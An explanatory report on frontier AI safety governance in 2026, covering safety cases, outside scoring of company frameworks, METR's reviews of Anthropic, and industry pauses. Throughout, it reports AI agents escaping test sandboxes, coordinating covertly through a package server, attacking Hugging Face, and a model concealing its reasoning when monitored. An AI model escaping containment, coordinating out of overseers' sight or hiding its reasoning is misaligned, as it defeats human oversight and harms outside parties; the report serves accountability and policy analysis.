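Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout a system's development. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies more to the versions that AI researchers have proposed than to safety cases in general.

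OpenAI's dissenting report is a fairly good answer to this problem, because it gives somebody the job of finding what the authors missed. It resembles a "risk case", a written argument that a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which people had proposed as a replacement for safety cases. Asking for both seems more sensible, provided the dissenter has enough time and access to do more than comment on the authors' draft.

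### Who judges the case?

The leaders who can veto a training run at OpenAI work for OpenAI, whereas an oil company has to persuade a regulator. Even if those leaders sincerely care about safety, they may find it hard to stop a run that the next product depends on. The New York Times reported that, months before the July attack, executives overruled two employees who had warned them about monitoring.

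Internal dissent also requires people who are not afraid to disagree. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account of why it dismissed them, but a dissenting report is not worth much if its author fears being fired too.

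The three want OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases, help independent reviewers get established, and consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future rules. That would be closer to the offshore system, in which the company writes the safety case but does not decide whether to accept it.

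### Models that outgrow their evidence

A nuclear plant stays much the same after the regulator accepts its safety case, but an AI company trains a new model every few months. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledges that its argument from past experience can't show that all future models will be safe, because the argument works only when the previous model was similar and not much less capable. In August, it said its newer argument was limited because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

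Frequent tests during training, as in the three-day example, reduce this problem but don't remove it, because an ability could appear between two tests, or the model could learn to recognize the tests.

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the practice. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep updating the case until they retire the system. Most writers on AI safety cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to release, and argue that it's safe because testers found nothing badly wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

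In AI, a full safety case would cover early decisions, such as whether to build a more capable type of model whose reasoning is harder for people to read. It would also cover the organization itself. Feakins and colleagues think a safe organization becomes more important as systems become more capable, and they object to the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak systems. OpenAI's decisions in June support their view.

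OpenAI's guidelines address part of this complaint, since they apply during training and require a pause when new facts undermine the case. But a reinforcement learning run comes fairly late in development, after the company has chosen the model's design and trained it on a huge amount of text.

### What if nobody can make a good case?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover argues that reviewers will therefore have to rely on vague judgments while under great pressure to approve, and expects companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

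Westover also thinks that safety cases may stop a company too late. They can also miss dangers other than the model's own behavior, such as theft of the model or the methods for making it. These criticisms are about cases that a company makes before it deploys a model. A case before each training run would come earlier, which weakens the criticism about timing but not the one about theft. The programming agent example also leaves out theft, because its top claim covers only what the agent does.

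If nobody can make a compelling case that a run is safe enough, a strict reviewer should refuse to approve it. Westover predicts that reviewers will not be that strict, and the record so far gives little reason to expect otherwise when a major product is at stake.

But some claims are much easier to prove than others. Engineers can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet without needing a theory of the model's goals. Strictly requiring evidence on that one point might well have prevented both the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins that Anthropic found in July. Nobody has a comparable way to check that a model has no hidden goals. A company could therefore insist on strong proof of containment and assume that the model may misbehave. This approach works only until internal deployment, when the case for safety has to rest much more on the model's good behavior.

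## How well have the companies' practices held up under outside review?

Outsiders have examined the companies' safety work in some detail since 2025. Some score what the companies publish, while others, with a company's permission, have studied its unreleased models and read its internal documents. Their findings are mostly unflattering, though some of the low scores are less serious than they look.

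### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0 percent for not mentioning a practice to 100 percent for exemplary treatment. A company that wrote "we may consider" a precaution scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

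Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
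| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |

No company scored above 10 percent on searching for kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. Agents that turn a package server into a message board are one such risk. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks rely on words like "severe" without explaining how to measure them. On the danger of losing control of a model, most companies described planned research rather than safeguards.

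As Stelling and colleagues say, a low score against nuclear practice may just reflect how young the field is. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a new model will misbehave, so it would be odd to expect an estimate as reliable as those for nuclear reactors. The field's youth is a weaker explanation for the zeros that seven of the 12 companies scored on internal audit, which other industries have done for decades and which requires no new science.

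The bigger problem is that a company can have a good framework and not follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them. A company can also be more careful in private than its framework suggests, which this method would not detect.

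The two companies with the best scores later had the worst disclosed accidents. Both also searched for accidents and published what they found, so their record doesn't show that good frameworks are useless. But their frameworks barely covered hacking tests in a sandbox, so a high score was never evidence that those tests were safe. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which still included a promise to halt development that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

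SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati technology company G42, which came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's. Even a scrupulous scorer will tend to like a document that colleagues with the same idea of good risk management helped write.

Other rankings order the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also rated Google DeepMind higher. The edition that Stelling and colleagues compared with their own work used 33 indicators in six areas, and covered topics such as safety research as well as frameworks. Google DeepMind did better on the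 wider measures, even though Meta's written promises were firmer.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as having outsiders test their models and protecting the models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

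The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites this finding as evidence that companies keep voluntary promises inconsistently. Protecting weights matters for accidents as well as theft, since a company cannot take back a model that has leaked.

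However, a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and a company has a decent reason not to publish details of its security, since they could help attackers. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

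The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies kept their promises, though only weak evidence that any were broken. Wang and colleagues blame the commitments themselves, which were vague and came with no way to monitor them. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, explaining what they did and, in particular, what they changed as a result. A company that already tested its models in 2022 could keep a promise to test them without changing anything.

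The update to the *International AI Safety Report* also cites research finding that even leading companies with safety frameworks often have no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. In such a company, an accident doesn't automatically lead anyone to revise the rules that failed to prevent it.

### METR's warning in May

Published documents reveal little about how a company uses its best models internally. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies were using them. It studied what the models could do, how well they behaved, and how well the companies monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their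 own without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026).

That month, agents at OpenAI were already leaving each other notes on the package server. The July attack did not quite fit METR's description, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and they were trying to pass a test. But METR was right that agents could organize something large without the knowledge of the staff responsible for them, which would have sounded like the most far-fetched part of its warning. Despite that warning, OpenAI did not monitor all its tests in time.

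### Was Anthropic's research twice as fast?

METR's most detailed disagreement with a company is with Anthropic, over how much AI is speeding up the company's research. An error about this would affect the rest of Anthropic's safety planning.

Anthropic first addressed the risks from automated R&D in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that section in the spring and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that it is hard to get reliable answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. Because Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, METR wrote separate reviews of the original and the expected revision.

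In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said the speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2. METR read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

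The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wasn't told about the uncertainty. Someone who reads "not yet" will assume that the company is fairly sure and has some distance to go. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

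METR published a much larger assessment on the same day, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

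The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which complicates the comparison with Anthropic's "factor of 2." If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without the additional help from AI would be about 1.18. AI would then be multiplying progress by about 1.6, which is below two. But researchers were already getting some help from AI before October 2025, so its full effect is larger than this. The public numbers are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of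 two.

Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, which suggests that METR's work had some influence. But Anthropic based the declaration on forecasts, so it accepted the practical conclusion without conceding that the July models had already met the threshold.

### What the public could not see

METR's confidence comes largely from evidence it could not publish. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down.

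It is awkward for someone who worries that AI is moving too fast to object to this secrecy, since they should not want Anthropic to teach its competitors how to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz also thinks METR is implying that the case it saw is stronger than the one it could publish.

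But a reader who can't see the evidence has to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence matters much more. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. That is probably the most serious of these problems, because METR can find another way to pay for computing, but only Anthropic can give it access to the company.

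The company also influences what evaluators look at. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been one of the more direct measures of how much weight a company gives to safety.

A company's power to block a review is worse than a power to redact it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto, removed nothing, and got only minor changes. But a veto can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. If a company commissions ten reviews, five of them critical, and blocks three of the critical ones, the public sees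 seven reviews, five of them favorable. With redactions, readers at least know that a review exists, and METR's newer terms allow METR to disclose when a company has removed something and whether it mattered.

A company can also decline a test. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, partly because some of the information would help malicious people. It is therefore letting outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

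Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this arrangement is premature. Auditors in other fields check claims against settled standards, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, thinks safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. This argument seems right for the general science of AI risk, where researchers need to debate each other's evidence, but less persuasive for a fact like Anthropic's computing budget, which a trusted accountant could check without disclosing it.

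British members of Parliament have tried to get the redacted evidence. On December 4, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, told the House of Commons business committee that the company could not provide it. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

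Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic says it worries that the information would speed up its competitors, but a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. A confidential document can leak, but Anthropic has already accepted that risk with METR's staff.

Outsiders also rarely get to confirm that a company has fixed what they found. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, as it stood on and before July 21, and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

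### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, just after the attack on Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

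In both accounts, senior people in separate groups handle separate risks. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

TNW objects that no single team now has a complete view of safety at OpenAI. That worry is reasonable, since the company's incident leaders did not know in July what another team had seen in May. OpenAI had also dissolved two other safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. But the new arrangement could help, because experts who sit with the engineers may hear about problems sooner, while warnings filed with a central safety team can be forgotten. It also counts in the arrangement's favor that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, after the reported change.

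The old structure did not have a strong record either. The Preparedness team existed throughout May, June and July, and the accident still happened. An organization chart, like a framework, is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Knowing who can now stop a test, and whether anyone has done so, would be more informative.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

Some of OpenAI's promises are more than voluntary. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit that oversees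 the company also kept a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, looked at how well OpenAI had kept these commitments by September. It found some evidence in the company's favor. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Its requests for more information had delayed others, and Kolter said nobody had resisted.

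The evidence against is mostly about whether the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that it has any staff of its own. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the board of the company it oversees. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and after ten months it hadn't done so. It had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website.

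Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the escapes in May and June, or had any say in the decision to resume testing on July 7. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. If the committee learned of the escapes only after the attack, its power to stop a release would not have helped, because the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released.

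The coalition also accuses OpenAI of neglecting its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year, but 17 months after the last update, the document still did not mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to stop a release. The coalition also complains that OpenAI was still working out its safeguards for Critical models while Astra was in training. That complaint is fair, but the coalition also says OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical for hacking, whereas OpenAI said in August only that it could not rule this out.

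None of this proves that OpenAI broke an undertaking. The directors' duty concerns what they may consider when making a decision, and an outsider can see only the decision. Letting the hacking test continue on June 27 was a bad decision, but staff could have made it while thinking only of the mission. OpenAI also has not said publicly which decisions count as matters of "safety and security", so it is hard to say whether the duty covered a choice by on-call staff. The coalition wants OpenAI to answer this in the first annual public report the agreements require, and to say what the committee knew and when.

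## What keeps a company from giving accidents more weight?

By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said publicly that frontier AI development might need to slow down. They presumably care about accidents to some extent, yet their companies still do work they know is hazardous. They most often give competition as the reason.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

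The announcement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least find out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, approves of the clause for much the same reason, but doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more careful than the competitor. Even if OpenAI did, the standard would be low, because OpenAI could still be the second least careful developer.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause, a change that Williams and Freund discuss in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.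 Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining those safeguards loosely, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. But a company can close a sandbox's route to the internet without help from its competitors or the government.

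Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. Most of them involve a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, called "highly capable" below.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
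| Every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model also has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a promise would matter most. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But any company is always free to pause, and a promise is useful because it binds the company when it would rather carry on.

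In August 2026, Anthropic argued that it did not need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause a few days later. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it did not also commit to a pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training and testing following the July incidents.

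These statements don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic had slowed only some of its work. But a competitor who read the August statement would have thought Anthropic was moving faster than it was. If companies feel pressure to race, they have a good reason to announce their pauses promptly.

The claim that no company can survive slowing down alone also looks too strong. On September 3, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, 16 days after it disclosed its pause. A pause of a few weeks evidently did not ruin the company, although a six-month pause might have.

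### The staff letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development across the industry.

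The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, which they could do without changing any of their decisions.

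Bolder letters have achieved even less. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. The 2026 letter asks for a way to check that competitors have slowed down too. Companies often cite the lack of one as their reason for carrying on, so building it would remove that excuse.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that some people in the industry thought the letter had caused the training pauses. The accidents seem a more likely cause, since Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

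### OpenAI's proposal for shared checks

By mid-September, OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Altman told staff that the companies might slow down together but that competitors could refuse, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a joint framework immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

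OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and, at each one, would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does, and every competitor would face the same delay.

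OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. The company has published its own scores over time to help establish a common measure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass. It is also unclear who would review the evidence. Perplexity may be a poor guide to accident risk, because two models could predict text equally well even if reinforcement learning had made one of them much more persistent. That kind of training contributed a lot to the July attack.

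The first check is on monitoring, which is awkward for OpenAI. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew someone was watching. Blumenthal complained about this in the letter to Altman. A competitor could fairly ask whether Astra would have passed the check. More charitably, OpenAI may want a shared rule because it finds this sort of restraint hard to manage alone.

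### Would a joint pause be illegal?

US competition law could hinder a joint pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the good and bad effects of an agreement between competitors, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A promise by several companies to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

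Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would pause, and the others would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. If they sign a formal agreement, the risk is much higher. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger the pauses, the risk is somewhere in between. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, also help prove that an agreement exists.

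Safety may not be a defense against an antitrust claim. An engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding argued that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the harm from an AI accident would be catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple damages.

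The government could remove much of this problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and they could explain when a safety pause is acceptable. Congress could also require pauses, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff backed in July 2026 would exempt AI companies that share information about threats. The exemption might help a company warn others about a flaw its agents had found, but it doesn't seem to cover a pause.

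Competition law is a real obstacle to a formal joint pause, but it is a poor excuse for not taking smaller steps, since a company can stop its own tests without asking a competitor.

### What a delay costs

OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, and it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, according to The Next Web. Much of that money buys computing power, which costs nearly as much when it sits idle. If a company spends $50 billion a year on computing, an 11-day pause that leaves a third of it unused wastes about $500 million, not counting any sales lost because the next model is late. The company can reduce the waste by giving the computers other work, as OpenAI did in August when it ran smaller training jobs.

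Safety monitoring also uses computing power that a company could sell to customers when capacity is short. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass on the cost of its new monitoring. A few weeks later, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing subscribers' use of Astra was straining its capacity.

OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly in trillion-dollar offerings. Investors who pay that much will expect fast growth. Governments may hesitate to interfere because about 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios. But a share offering can help safety, because a company has to tell investors about serious risks and they can sue if it hides one. Anthropic, for instance, used a securities filing to declare that it had met its threshold for faster AI research.

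It is hard to say how often money is the deciding factor. Both companies paused work while preparing their offerings, so financial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause. But OpenAI's executives had put the release schedule ahead of employees' worries about monitoring. Financial pressure may do more to shorten pauses than to prevent them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine but said its length would depend partly on the market.

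### Why near misses stay private

OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of the July attack, and Senator Blumenthal responded with a letter containing a long list of questions. He asked OpenAI to describe every incident in which agents had escaped containment, every website they had used to coordinate, and any safety committee recommendation the company had rejected. He also noted that breaking into other firms could be a federal crime. The questions were reasonable, but a developer that had kept quiet about a similar escape would not have had to answer them.

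The risk of lawsuits also discourages companies from disclosing accidents. OpenAI and Altman were already defendants in several cases alleging negligence and wrongful death, according to Fortune (2026). Those cases are not about escaped agents, but anyone who sued over an escape could use a company's own statement that staff saw the warning and let the test continue. A company has even less reason to disclose a near miss, because there is no victim who might reveal it first.

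Anthropic's policy is one way around this problem. It requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and describe any noteworthy departure from its stated safety practices. In an August report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons had not covered 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most news coverage was about other parts of the report.

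Under a routine rule like this, nobody has to decide each time whether to volunteer bad news. The penalty for honesty also seems to have been small in this case. But Anthropic wrote the rule, judges what is noteworthy and can change it. Blumenthal wants Congress to require independent audits, which would take the decision away from the company. Aviation offers confidentiality and some protection from punishment to people who report promptly, and AI companies would probably report more near misses on similar terms.

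### Who can stop the work?

At OpenAI, safety advisers make recommendations and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and what to do about training and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterward. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

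*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that OpenAI will do whatever its leaders want, and that its advisers or board probably wouldn't object successfully. That may be too cynical about releases, since the chair of the safety committee has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance.

But accidents inside a company often depend on people much lower in the hierarchy. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that employees decided how to supervise the agents in the hacking tests, what to do when the agents tried to escape, and how soon to resume. The coalition argues that OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general cover these decisions, but it is not obvious that they do. The attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include everything the safety committee's members do and decide,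 the coalition reports, but an on-call engineer is not a member.

Someone on call may also be reluctant to use their power to stop a test. Suppose that 2 percent of alarms are real, that stopping a test costs $200,000, and that a break-out nobody stops costs $50 million. Ignoring an alarm then costs $1 million on average, so the company should want staff to stop the test at every alarm. But an engineer who does this will be wrong 49 times out of 50, and colleagues will notice each wasted day, while letting the tests run will nearly always look sensible.

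Staff will probably stop too few tests unless the company makes it clear that it wants the 49 false alarms. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause unless they can quickly rule out a real problem partly does this. Anthropic's monitor goes further by blocking the agent itself, so staff don't need the courage to step in.

### Protecting people who raise concerns

Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets an update on these reports every quarter. Anthropic promises to protect people who file reports from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, it published an update that lets employees ask informally whether something might be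 a breach.

These are good protections, but they are Anthropic's own promises, and they apply to breaches of its policy. Its hacking tests may not have broken any rule in the policy before they went wrong. An employee who thinks a permitted test is dangerous has less protection.

Employees also need to know about the risks their company is taking. In February, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. In July, it changed this to a lightly redacted copy for those staff and the full report for at least 200 employees. Many potential critics can still read the full report, but probably fewer than before.

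People who cannot change a company from inside often leave. When Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, he said that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Felstead (2026) recalls in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Resigning lets a person speak more freely, but it removes someone who might have stopped the next bad test. Employees risk less by signing a letter with 1,200 colleagues, especially when the chief executive has signed it too, but a letter that carries so little risk is unlikely to name a particular test that should not go ahead.

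California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives some employees stronger protection. If staff who work on the most serious risks report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a manager who can act on the report. But to be protected, an employee worried about a leaky sandbox would have to connect it to a possible catastrophe, and most near misses are not obviously that serious.

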